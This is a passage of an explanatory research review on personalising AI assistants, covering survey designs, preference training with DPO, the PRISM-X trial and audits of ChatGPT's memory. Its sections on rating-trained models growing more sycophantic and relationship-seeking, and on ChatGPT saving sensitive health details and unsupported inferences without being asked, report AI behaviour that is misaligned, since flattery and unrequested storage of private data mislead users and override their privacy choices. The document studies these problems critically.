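In a conjoint experiment, people compare whole packages of features. A participant might choose between a free assistant that remembers every chat and one that costs £5 a month and uses only written instructions. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature attracts or repels people, and what price would compensate for it. CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* includes conjoint analysis. But in a study of acceptability, people may pick the less objectionable of two packages they dislike, so the survey should let them reject both.

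A small vignette design would be enough to address the problem in PRISM-X. Every scenario could begin "Your assistant knows that..." and end "It uses this only to adapt its answers to you, and you can delete it at any time." Researchers would vary the information and how the assistant obtained it. The scores in this table are invented.

| The assistant knows that... | You told it | It inferred it from your chats |
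|---|---|---|
| you prefer short answers | 75 | 70 |
| you have been feeling low | 60 | 45 |

Each comparison has its own meaning:

- In the "You told it" column, the scores of 75 and 60 differ by 15 points. The user volunteered the information both times, so this is the effect of the kind of data.
- Across the top row, 75 and 70 differ by 5 points. This is the effect of inference for a harmless fact.
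- Across the bottom row, 60 and 45 differ by 15 points, so inference costs 10 points more for mood than for answer length. This extra cost is the interaction.
- From top left to bottom right, 75 and 45 differ by 30 points, which combines all three effects: 15 + 5 + 10.

The last comparison resembles the one in PRISM-X between written instructions and psychological characteristics. A researcher who had only those two scores might put the whole difference down to inference, or to intimacy, and be wrong both times. The regression for the full design keeps the effects apart:

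Y = β_0 + β_1·Mood + β_2·Inferred + β_3·(Mood × Inferred) + u_i + ε

"Mood" is 1 if the scenario concerns low mood and 0 otherwise, and "Inferred" is coded the same way. As in PRISM-X, u_i accounts for a participant's general enthusiasm and ε is the remaining variation. With the invented scores, β_0 is 75, β_1 is −15, β_2 is −5 and β_3 is −10. If 530 people each rated all four scenarios once, with as much remaining variation as in PRISM-X, the margin of error for β_3 would be about 3.6 points, small enough to detect a 10-point interaction easily.

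A third row about the user's age would help settle whether demographics belong with the active or the passive sources. Researchers would also have to keep accuracy constant, because inferences can be wrong. Of the 215 conclusions that Monteiro and colleagues showed to users, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate but uncomfortable. The phrase "knows that" implies that the assistant is right. Without it, people might give inference a low score only because they fear mistakes.

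Research on advertising suggests that the right-hand column really would score lower. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) studied how shoppers react when they learn why they are seeing an advertisement. People found it less acceptable for a firm to use something it had inferred about them than something they had stated. They also objected more to the use of information from elsewhere on the web than from the site they were visiting. The paper compares inference to a friend speculating aloud that you are trying to lose weight, which may be true but is better left for you to bring up.

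RetailWire's *Will greater transparency drive a digital targeting backlash?* reports that interest in buying a product was 17 per cent lower when the advertisement relied on inferred information, and that people were 24 per cent less likely to buy when it relied on their clicks on another website. People may accept inferences more readily in an AI assistant's personalised answers, which are supposed to help them, than in advertisements, which mainly serve the seller.

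Researchers can also ask only about inferred data and vary its type. In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), 400 students considered an AI system that infers personal data to identify likely dropouts or the best candidate for a job. The six types of data included demographics, personality traits and cognitive disability, and the students judged 14 possible harms, such as manipulation and discrimination. This design can show whether an inferred disability worries people more than an inferred age, but not how much of the worry is about inference, because the study has no version in which students supply the facts themselves.

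### Simulated respondents and AI-written answers

Large vignette studies need many participants, and language models can answer questionnaires for much less than £12 an hour. Kirk and colleagues tested how well a language model imitates people by having GPT-4o play each participant in the experiment. The model received the participant's demographics, written instructions and description of their own values. In the easier version of the task, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the AI models. In the harder version, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

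The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and for each pair a simulated user either agrees with the participant about which model is better or disagrees:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / 6

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 is what random rankings would produce on average, and −1 means opposite rankings. The average was 0.22 in the easier version and 0.11 in the harder one. To measure how consistent people were with themselves, the researchers compared the ranking implied by each participant's scores for the models with the ranking that person gave directly. The result was 0.57.

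In pairwise comparisons, the simulated users agreed with the participant about 61 per cent of the time in the easier version and 56 per cent in the harder one; chance would give 50 per cent. They picked the participant's favourite model in 40.1 per cent of trials in the easier version and 32.3 per cent in the harder one. Chance would give 25 per cent, and using the participant's own scores gave 68.8 per cent.

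The simulation did much better on averages. Its estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or above, although the easier version swapped the top two. A simulated survey might therefore get the broad order of the six data sources right. That would not be very impressive, since most people could guess that written instructions would be more acceptable than a camera.

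A simulated survey would be least reliable on questions that averages can't answer, such as how many people object and who they are. GPT-4o's simulated participants resembled one another much more than the real participants did, so a simulated survey would probably understate disagreement. The order of the options could also distort the results. In the harder version, simulated users ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last-listed one best in 7.2 per cent. For humans, the figures were 24.1 and 28.6 per cent. A simulated survey that always listed written instructions first could make them look popular simply because of their position.

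These results concern rankings of chatbots, and opinions about personal data may be easier or harder to imitate. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, and Kirk and colleagues call their simulation method relatively naive. A newer system might do better, but researchers would still have to compare its answers with those of real people to the same questions. For now, simulated respondents are more useful for testing drafts, for instance to find vignettes that are ambiguous or make no sense.

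Some paid panel members may have a chatbot answer for them to save time. The conversations in PRISM-X suggest that participants generally wrote their own messages. An AI grader scored messages from 1 to 10 for how natural they were, and participants averaged 7.28 while GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.27. The participants' messages were also informal and often ungrammatical, unlike most chatbot writing. The answers to the attitude questions can't be checked this way because participants gave them on sliders.

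The effect of automated responses would depend on how they were generated. If a program set every slider to 80 and its questionnaires made up 5 per cent of the total, the average for physiological signals would rise from 35.8 to 38.0, the average for chat history would rise from 64.0 to 64.8, and the gap between active and passive sources would shrink from 21.7 to 20.6 points. Responses from a chatbot imitating a typical person would be harder to notice. They would rate written instructions high and cameras low, making the ranking look stronger than it was among real participants.

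## Written instructions and ratings of answers

PRISM-X participants found written instructions and ratings of answers the two most acceptable sources of data for personalisation. An instruction can affect the next answer, but an assistant usually needs many ratings before its answers change noticeably. Ratings can also reflect tastes that users never put into words, including some they might not want an assistant to indulge.

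### What people write

In 2023, the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote instructions averaging 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these instructions by the values people mentioned. Most often, participants asked for truthfulness (49 per cent), followed by friendly help, usefulness, politeness and safety (21 to 23 per cent each). These percentages are approximate, because two people who sorted the same sample of instructions agreed only moderately.

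Even the most popular request, for truthfulness, can mean several things. Some participants wanted plain facts, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted every side of a dispute so that they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular claims that they thought an AI might censor. For example, two people might both write "be truthful" in their prompts and ask whether a low-carbohydrate diet is healthy, though one wants the official guidance and the other wants the arguments of those who dispute it.

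Participants also disagreed with one another. While 131 liked the idea of an AI that seems human, 76 disliked it, and 106 wanted guardrails (limits on what an AI will discuss or do) while 38 objected to them. Written instructions work well despite such conflicts because each person's prompt contains only that person's wishes. They can also include conditions, such as one participant's statement that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two answers can't express such a condition. It also leaves out why the person preferred one answer, and how strongly.

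Other parts of a system prompt can conflict with a person's instructions. PRISM-X prompted all four models to answer in about 50 words, so participants whose instructions asked for detailed explanations were unlikely to get them.

Some people also give a model little useful information. In the published record of the retired man, the self-written preferences are all about how people achieve more when they work together, so a model can't tell from them whether he likes bullet points. His portrait does mention good grammar and a dislike of slang, which GPT-4o must have taken from something else he wrote or chose.

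### How instructions hold up over two years

When Kirk and colleagues had participants reread their 2023 instructions, 488 of the 530 (92 per cent) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences, and 248 (46.8 per cent) edited it when given the chance. These results are compatible because people can agree with an instruction and still want to add an exception.

Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. People who edited their instructions changed an average of 121 characters, counting insertions, deletions and replacements. At six characters per word, including the space, this is about 20 words, or half the length of a typical set of instructions. Some people only corrected their spelling, but others dropped rules, added exceptions or asked for better evidence. An assistant that kept using the old text would have been broadly right about what most people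 wanted, but would have missed changes that nearly half of them made.

The 92 per cent figure probably overstates how stable preferences are. Participants were judging their own words, and many people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In a stricter test, participants would write new instructions before seeing their old ones.

The researchers also used a language model to sort the instructions into 20 themes. Only one theme, the wish for guidance tailored to the individual, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 per cent of participants in 2023 to 49.8 per cent in 2025. But more than half the 2025 instructions were unedited copies of the 2023 ones, so the comparison was unlikely to show much change.

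### How ratings become training data

A user who asks what to cook tonight might rate a single short recipe 80 out of 100 and a list of ten ideas 40. For training, software records the question, x, the preferred answer, y₁, and the rejected answer, y₂. It doesn't record the size of the gap, so scores of 80 and 78 would produce the same record.

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model during training with a frozen copy of the original, using this quantity:

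m = log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. If training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, m is positive. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β·m)

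The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as the predicted chance that the person prefers y₁. The constant β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how far the model moves from the original.

Before training, the two models are identical, so m is 0, the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short recipe and halves that of the list, m becomes 1.39. The predicted chance rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

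Ordinary DPO treats everyone's pairs alike. For the model with individual codes, the researchers used a personalised version, P-DPO, which counts each pair twice:

loss = −[α · log σ(β·m_user) + (1 − α) · log σ(β·m_generic)]

For m_user, the software puts the user's own code before the question, and the term falls when the model favours the answer that user chose. For m_generic, it uses the generic code that new users receive, and the term falls when the model favours the same answer with that code. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, which count equally at 0.5, the value in PRISM-X. If α were 0, the individual codes would not be trained. If it were 1, the generic code would not be trained and new users would get worse answers.

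Suppose Ana prefers the short recipe and Ben prefers the list. Their choices roughly cancel out in the generic term, but in the user-specific term, Ana's code can shift towards short recipes and Ben's towards lists. A preference they share, such as for recipes that work, can go into the common weights.

PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person, which is not much data for learning individual tastes. Only ten numbers in each code are specific to one user.

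### The blind trial of four models

The table shows how participants rated the four PRISM-X models, from 0 to 100, after the longer conversations. Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences. The last three columns give differences from the generic model, in points.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating | Rating, adjusted for length | Seemed to know the user's preferences |
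|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| Generic | 22.0% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Prompted with personal details | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −3.9 |

If participants had no preference, each model would get 25 per cent of first choices. Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, which did better than the prompted one. The order was the same when participants said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. They offered 43 cents more for the model with individual codes than for the generic model, 33 cents more for the pooled model and 22 cents less for the prompted one. These bids were hypothetical, as no one had to pay.

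The individual codes added little. They raised ratings by 1.5 points over pooled fine-tuning, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the model with codes would win 51 per cent of direct comparisons with the pooled model. The 1.5-point gain also depends on how the analysis treats errors. About 7 per cent of conversations included an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had more of these than the others. The gap is 4.0 points without any correction for errors, and 0.7 points if the analysis leaves out every trial that had one.

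One possible reason is that people's tastes in answers are largely the same. Another is that participants raised similar topics two years apart, so the pooled model may already have learned what people with those interests like. The trial can't separate these explanations.

#### The effect of length

Participants liked longer answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57 per cent higher odds that an answer would be the participant's first choice. Opening answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones.

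Adjusting for length shrinks all the differences in ratings by just over 40 per cent. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining lead of the model with individual codes as a sign that adapting to individuals does more than lengthen the text. However, the pooled model keeps a lead of 2.5 points without adapting to anyone, which weakens this argument. Only the other 0.7 points of the individual model's lead could come from the codes. In the final rankings, the two fine-tuned models had the same advantage after adjusting for length. The model with codes did somewhat better on opening choices, where it kept 14 per cent higher odds than the generic model while the pooled model's lead vanished.

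Adjusting for length may also remove a real improvement, for example when a longer recipe is better because it includes the oven temperature.

#### What participants took for personalisation

Participants thought the pooled model was more likely than the generic one to know their preferences, although it had no information about who was asking. They thought the prompted model was the least likely to know them, although it was the only one that had a written description of them. In 79 per cent of cases in the opening round, the answer they liked best was also the one they found most personalised. People apparently take a good answer as a sign that the assistant knows them. If so, users can't be expected to tell from the answers alone which of their data an assistant is using.

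#### What the trial leaves open about instructions

The poor result for prompting does not show how well written instructions work, because nobody tested them alone. Only half the participants had the longer prompt, which combined their instructions with demographic details and GPT-4o's portrait. In the regression, it scored 0.9 points higher than the prompt with demographic details alone (95 per cent confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7). The paper also reports average ratings of 59 for the longer prompt and 52 for the shorter one, which are hard to reconcile with the regression result.

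The researchers also used small models, open versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger one scored 6 points lower than the smaller, which suggests that something other than capability limited its score. Kirk and colleagues call their prompting a non-competitive baseline and expect the method to work better on frontier models. A current assistant might follow "give me the short version first, then the sources" far more reliably than either Llama model did.

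### What people say matters and what they reward

Written instructions tell an assistant a user's stated preferences, while ratings of its answers show revealed preferences. If people always rated highly what they said they wanted, developers could use whichever was easier to collect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether they do, using 29,347 answers from the original PRISM data that 1,396 participants had rated in 2023.

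The researchers took stated preferences from sliders on which participants had rated how important seven attributes were to them: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with their own values. These attributes are more abstract than many written instructions. Nearly everyone rated some of them highly, with averages of almost 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and factuality, so the main analysis used each person's relative priorities.

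Revealed preferences were measured by how ratings varied among answers to the same question. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although none of the sliders covered it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the question was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher, lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher, and language of refusal with ratings 2.1 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. The models were told to stay under 50 words, so a longer answer often meant 70 words instead of 45, and the result doesn't imply that people want essay-length answers.

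#### Three ways to measure an attribute

Chen and colleagues tried three measures of how factual each answer is, so that they could test whether people who say they value facts also rate factual answers higher. Alignment in the table is the number of extra rating points people give an answer that is one standard deviation stronger on an attribute, for each additional standard deviation of priority they place on that attribute.

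| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average alignment across attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Count numbers and capitalised words | 0.00 |
| A mixture of features | Combine 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict how factual people found an answer | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Take the average factuality score that other participants gave to the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

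With the first measure, people's priorities seem unrelated to their ratings. With the third, people who prioritise factuality give higher ratings to models that others find factual. The difference between these two results is statistically clear. The result for the mixture of features falls between them and can't be reliably distinguished from either.

The first measure fails because numbers and capital letters don't make a statement true, however many it contains, as in "In 1987, Paris hosted 4,000 Belgian chess players". The count had almost no association with how factual participants found an answer, so they evidently didn't judge factuality that way. Two of the other single features, for coherence and for multiple viewpoints, did somewhat better.

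The third measure uses human judgements of the attribute itself. It could still mislead if some models were better at everything, since people would then prefer those models whatever their priorities. Models that scored well on one attribute did tend to score well on the rest. But when Chen and colleagues deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, such as factuality with creativity, average alignment fell from 0.93 to −0.06. The 0.93 comes from testing the third measure separately, while the table gives results for all three together. People's priorities therefore correspond to something specific in their ratings, though the effect is much smaller than that of length.

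#### Limited self-insight or the wrong measure

Psychologists have long found that people explain their choices with plausible theories that may have little to do with the real causes. This limited self-insight could explain a weak link between priorities and ratings, but so could a bad measure of the attributes. Alignment improved from the first measure to the third, which suggests that poor measurement explains at least part of the weak link, because a better measure should not improve alignment for people with no insight into their priorities.

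The third measure also has a statistical advantage because it averages many people's opinions, which removes noise that affects a measure taken from a single answer. It describes the model that wrote the answer, and it draws only on answers that participants picked as their favourites. Some of the improvement may come from these differences rather than from a closer match to what people mean by "factual".

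People may also know what they want without knowing what makes them think they are getting it. In the PRISM data, participants found longer answers more factual and better at covering several viewpoints. Someone could sincerely ask for facts and then rate a longer answer higher without noticing that its length made it more convincing. Participants' reasons for choosing an answer fit this account, because they closely matched how well participants thought the answer did on each attribute and had very little to do with the measured features of the text. However, participants gave their reasons and rated the attributes at the same time, so a general liking for the answer could have influenced both.

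The evidence favours a mixture of the two explanations. People seem to know reasonably well which qualities they value, but less well which features make a text seem to have them. This is a problem for training on ratings, because a model can learn to write text that seems to have those qualities but doesn't.

#### Concrete requests

People were more informative when they commented on particular answers. Participants could write feedback after each conversation, and software searched it for requests such as "shorter" or "more detail". By this count, 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter answers and 24 per cent asked for longer ones. The software missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

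People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their other conversations. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of those conversations would reward length by about 3 points less than someone who never raised the subject. This is a large reduction from the average of 5.6 points, but such a person would still slightly favour the longer answer. The association was weaker but still held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

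A settings page that asks "How long should answers usually be?" might therefore help more than one that asks users to rank accuracy, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues suggest testing direct questions like this, which would be easy to turn into written instructions. They would not suit every preference, because some, such as truthfulness, have no simple measure like word count.

#### How much personal information helps prediction

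The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model that used only the group's general tastes was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. They added different kinds of personal information to this model and, separately, replaced it with a more flexible pooled model.

| Change | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
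| More flexible pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |
| The person's requests in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written instructions | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| The person's priorities on the sliders | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |

Out of 10,000 pairs, the best personal information would give 13 more correct predictions, and the better pooled model would give 111 more. This agrees with the PRISM-X trial, where most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the individual codes came from the same 2023 ratings.

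Chen and colleagues' test was biased against written instructions because it measured how closely the wording of an answer resembled the wording of the person's instructions. A short answer doesn't resemble the sentence "please keep it short", so this method misses instructions that a language model could easily follow.

Despite the small gains, the analysis found stable differences in people's tastes, above all in how they react to length. If reactions to length follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, but these people are hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. In simulations with real differences of the same size, six conversations gave equally unreliable estimates. An assistant with hundreds of ratings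 from one user might do much better, but neither study tested one.

### What raters reward may not serve them

Training on ratings changed other traits of the answers besides their length. Kirk and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking, in which the assistant presents itself as a friend, claims shared experiences or encourages an emotional bond. The researchers estimated how much fine-tuning changed each trait and how strongly each trait was associated with participants' ratings. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the success of the fine-tuned models.

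| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Associated change in rating | Product, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 per point | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points. The fine-tuned models as a group scored 6.9 points higher than the generic and prompted models combined, so these four traits could account for most of the difference. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking make up about 30% of the total. The calculation treats associations as causes and combines figures from separate regressions, so it can only suggest orders of magnitude. The largest contribution may have come from answers that deal with users' actual situations, which users have good reason to want.

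The fine-tuned models were not extremely sycophantic. The one with individual codes averaged 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking. But developers train commercial assistants repeatedly, and each round can reinforce what raters rewarded in the last. Conversations also showed a weak feedback effect. When participants became more flattering towards a fine-tuned model, its replies became slightly more sycophantic, and the reverse also happened.

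These changes can conflict with people's written instructions. In the 2023 instructions, 43 of the 1,500 participants asked for an AI that seeks a relationship with the user, and 15 asked for the opposite. Almost half wanted truthfulness, which is hard to combine with unearned praise. Pooled fine-tuning made the answers more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking regardless of what each person had written. Adding the person's instructions to a fine-tuned model's prompt might correct this, but PRISM-X did not test that combination.

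People can approve of a source of data and still get a result they would object to. A participant who finds the use of ratings highly acceptable knows that the system will learn from their judgements, but not which feature of an answer it will learn to repeat. Suppose someone shares a business plan and gives a score of 90 to a reply that praises the idea and spots an error in the budget. They may have been grateful for the correction, but the training record contains only the preferred reply and the rejected one, so training can make praise more likely as well as corrections.

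The trial lasted less than an hour and couldn't show whether such changes harm anyone. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that links sycophantic AI to less considerate behaviour towards other people, and links repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. Developers could look for such problems by asking users to rate the same advice again a week later, when they know whether it helped. The person with the business plan might then rate the corrected budget higher than before and the praise lower.

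## Chat history and assistant memory

Users choose what to put in a written instruction or a rating, but chat history builds up whether they mean it to or not. Someone who asks an assistant for a sick note, a cheap recipe and advice about a quarrel with a sister also reveals something about their job, diet and family. PRISM-X participants expected access to their chat history to be nearly as useful as access to their ratings, but they scored it much lower on autonomy.

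### How an old chat affects a new answer

Software usually uses past chats to personalise replies in four steps: selection, storage, retrieval and insertion. Suppose a user mentions in March that milk upsets their stomach. The software selects the remark as worth keeping and stores it as "User avoids milk". In June, the user asks for a pudding recipe. The software retrieves the note because it concerns food and inserts it into the text the model receives. The model then suggests a sorbet, without any change to its weights.

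ChatGPT has stored such notes in two ways. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, short entries that ChatGPT writes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later the company added "dreaming", a background process that goes through many past chats and compiles what it finds. Users have some control at each step:

| Step | What the software does | What a ChatGPT user can do |
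|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks out material that may be useful later | Use a temporary chat, or turn memory off |
| Storage | Saves an entry or updates a summary | Read, correct or delete what is on display |
| Retrieval | Looks for stored material relevant to the new request | Turn off saved memories or chat history separately; ask ChatGPT not to mention a topic |
| Insertion | Gives the model that material along with the request | Check which past chats appear as sources, after the answer |

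In January 2026, OpenAI began showing paying subscribers which past chats were used in an answer, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a temporary chat protects only people who choose it before they start typing. Someone who realises halfway through that they have said too much has to look for the stored entry afterwards.

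Retrieval can also bring back more than the request needs. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), which tests how memory systems handle sensitive history, includes a user asking for ideas for a quiet outing alone. One system retrieved broad preferences, but two others also retrieved family conflict, a bereavement and the mother's house. When the researchers passed one system's results to four language models, all four worked the personal history into their suggestions. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. It does show why searching by topic isn't enough, because grief may be relevant to a quiet outing even though the user hadn't brought it up.

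### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Outsiders can't normally inspect a company's memory system. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's using the GDPR, the European data protection law that lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific and living mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data and donated it to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

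The files record each time ChatGPT called its internal memory tool. The researchers traced every call back to the message that triggered it and found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced these entries, about one prompt in eleven led to a new entry.

#### Who started it

Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words. Their examples of these words are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have had to miss hundreds to change these percentages much.

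#### Personal and sensitive data

GPT-4o labelled 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR. This figure is rough, because the model agreed with human labellers only 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 entries. It also depends on a narrow reading of the law. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so on a broad reading even "User likes Nirvana" counts if it is attached to someone's account. The 28 per cent are probably entries that themselves contain identifying details, such as a name or occupation.

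Seven per cent of entries, or about 144, contained data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. Health was the most common, and 35 per cent of participants had health information in memory. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT would not store sensitive information unless the user asked. Users had requested 84 entries in total, so at least about 60 of the sensitive entries were saved without a request.

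#### Psychological insights

The researchers found psychological information in 52 per cent of entries, using a broad definition that covered desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions and the understanding of non-literal language. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals such as wanting shorter emails, appeared in 73 per cent of these entries.

Emotions appeared in 14 per cent of the psychological entries, or about 150 of the 2,050 entries overall. One entry recorded that a user had sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Such an entry is much closer to the "mood, personality traits or mental health" that PRISM-X participants judged. The 52 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of entries that people would find as objectionable as a psychological profile.

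#### How faithful the entries were

Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of memories were grounded in what users had said. They compared the words of each memory with the user's history, including earlier memories. When the comparison is limited to the message that triggered the memory, the figure falls to 47 per cent. Shared words are also weak evidence of grounding, since "User is a doctor" and "User needs a doctor" share most of their words but differ in meaning.

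A second, more informative test used GPT-4o to assess whether each entry followed from the user's history. In a check of 50 entries, its assessments matched the researchers' about 94 per cent of the time.

| Relation to what the user had said | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

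Most of the memories ChatGPT saved were accurate, but roughly one in five went beyond what the user had said. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. GPT-4o, which judged the entries, rated this one weakly supported because the user might have been asking for someone else. Some entries rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see.

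### Memory after the audit

The audit covered saved entries, but ChatGPT now relies more on its background process, called dreaming. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version of dreaming that can work without the older list of saved entries. It also updates outdated notes, such as one about a trip that is over. Users see a summary page, which The Decoder describes as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, with options to correct an item or stop ChatGPT from mentioning it.

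OpenAI's tests suggest that ChatGPT's new memory system is more useful. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's scores rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent for recalling facts, from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent for following preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent for accuracy over time, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

The change also makes the 96 per cent figure harder to update, because a summary compiled from dozens of chats has no single message that triggered it, and ChatGPT compiles it without being asked. The summary page makes memories easier to correct, but it shows only a summary of them, so users can't be sure they are seeing everything.

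Drawing on more chats may also bring in more sensitive material. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on all the prompts, including those ChatGPT had taken no notes on. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent, and the share with psychological information rose from 52 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent.

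### Chat history contains other sources

PRISM-X listed chat history, demographics and psychological characteristics as separate sources, but an assistant with access to chat history can often infer the other two. Monteiro and colleagues describe a two-step process in which software extracts facts the user stated, then draws conclusions the user didn't state. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her position, her relationship with her manager or her illness, but a language model can make plausible guesses about all three.

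Developers already build such profiles deliberately. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system that creates a digital double of a user by estimating 22 characteristics from stored conversations. These include the "Big Five" personality traits, loneliness and anxiety in close relationships. The system leaves a characteristic blank if it has too little evidence. Chats suit this kind of profiling because, as *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) points out, people use them to think through work problems, relationships and health at length, while search queries are fragments.

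Inferring personal traits from chat history complicates the PRISM-X ranking. If a participant gave chat history a score of 70 and psychological characteristics 40, it is unclear which score applies when the assistant infers their personality from old chats. The description of chat history mentioned that the model "learns implicitly" from replies, but not that it might learn about someone's mental health. Some participants may have understood this and not minded, while others may have pictured an assistant that remembers their diet. A company that cites the higher score to justify a personality profile would be relying on approval that many people may not have given.

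#### How people react to the conclusions

People can be comfortable seeing what a system infers about them. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users rated 77 per cent of the conclusions about them as accurate. Their comfort with all 215 conclusions averaged 4.0 out of 5, although the researchers had deliberately included sensitive ones. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. The general public might be less comfortable, since 15 of the 18 participants used language models daily and the group's self-rated familiarity with AI averaged 4.3 out of 5.

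The average also hides some strong reactions. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion, and surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the conclusion | Number | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

A woman whose chats suggested that she might be socially isolated reacted with "Oh, my God, it knows". She hadn't expected the system to infer this from what she had typed, though she didn't dispute it. A survey question about "chat history" can't measure this discomfort, because respondents don't yet know what a system could infer from their own chats.

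Participants also judged 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions useless to the system. One participant, P8, used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. P8 objected that information shared for one purpose had turned up in another context.

### Judging a data flow by its context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains P8's objection. It holds that people judge each flow of information by the norms of the setting, and that no information is private or public in itself. A flow has five parts: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Researchers who use the theory often add purpose as a sixth. A patient who tells a doctor about migraines expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

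With assistant memory, the same company can keep a user's data but use it for a new purpose. Someone might mention migraines to get advice about headaches, and months later the assistant might use that fact to recommend a quiet hotel. The user may be grateful or disturbed, depending on what they thought they had agreed to.

Tran and colleagues used the theory to design their survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Participants rated scenarios and said how willing they would be to give a chatbot four kinds of data, first for more personalised answers and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On this scale, 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement.

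| Data | For personalised answers | For a premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
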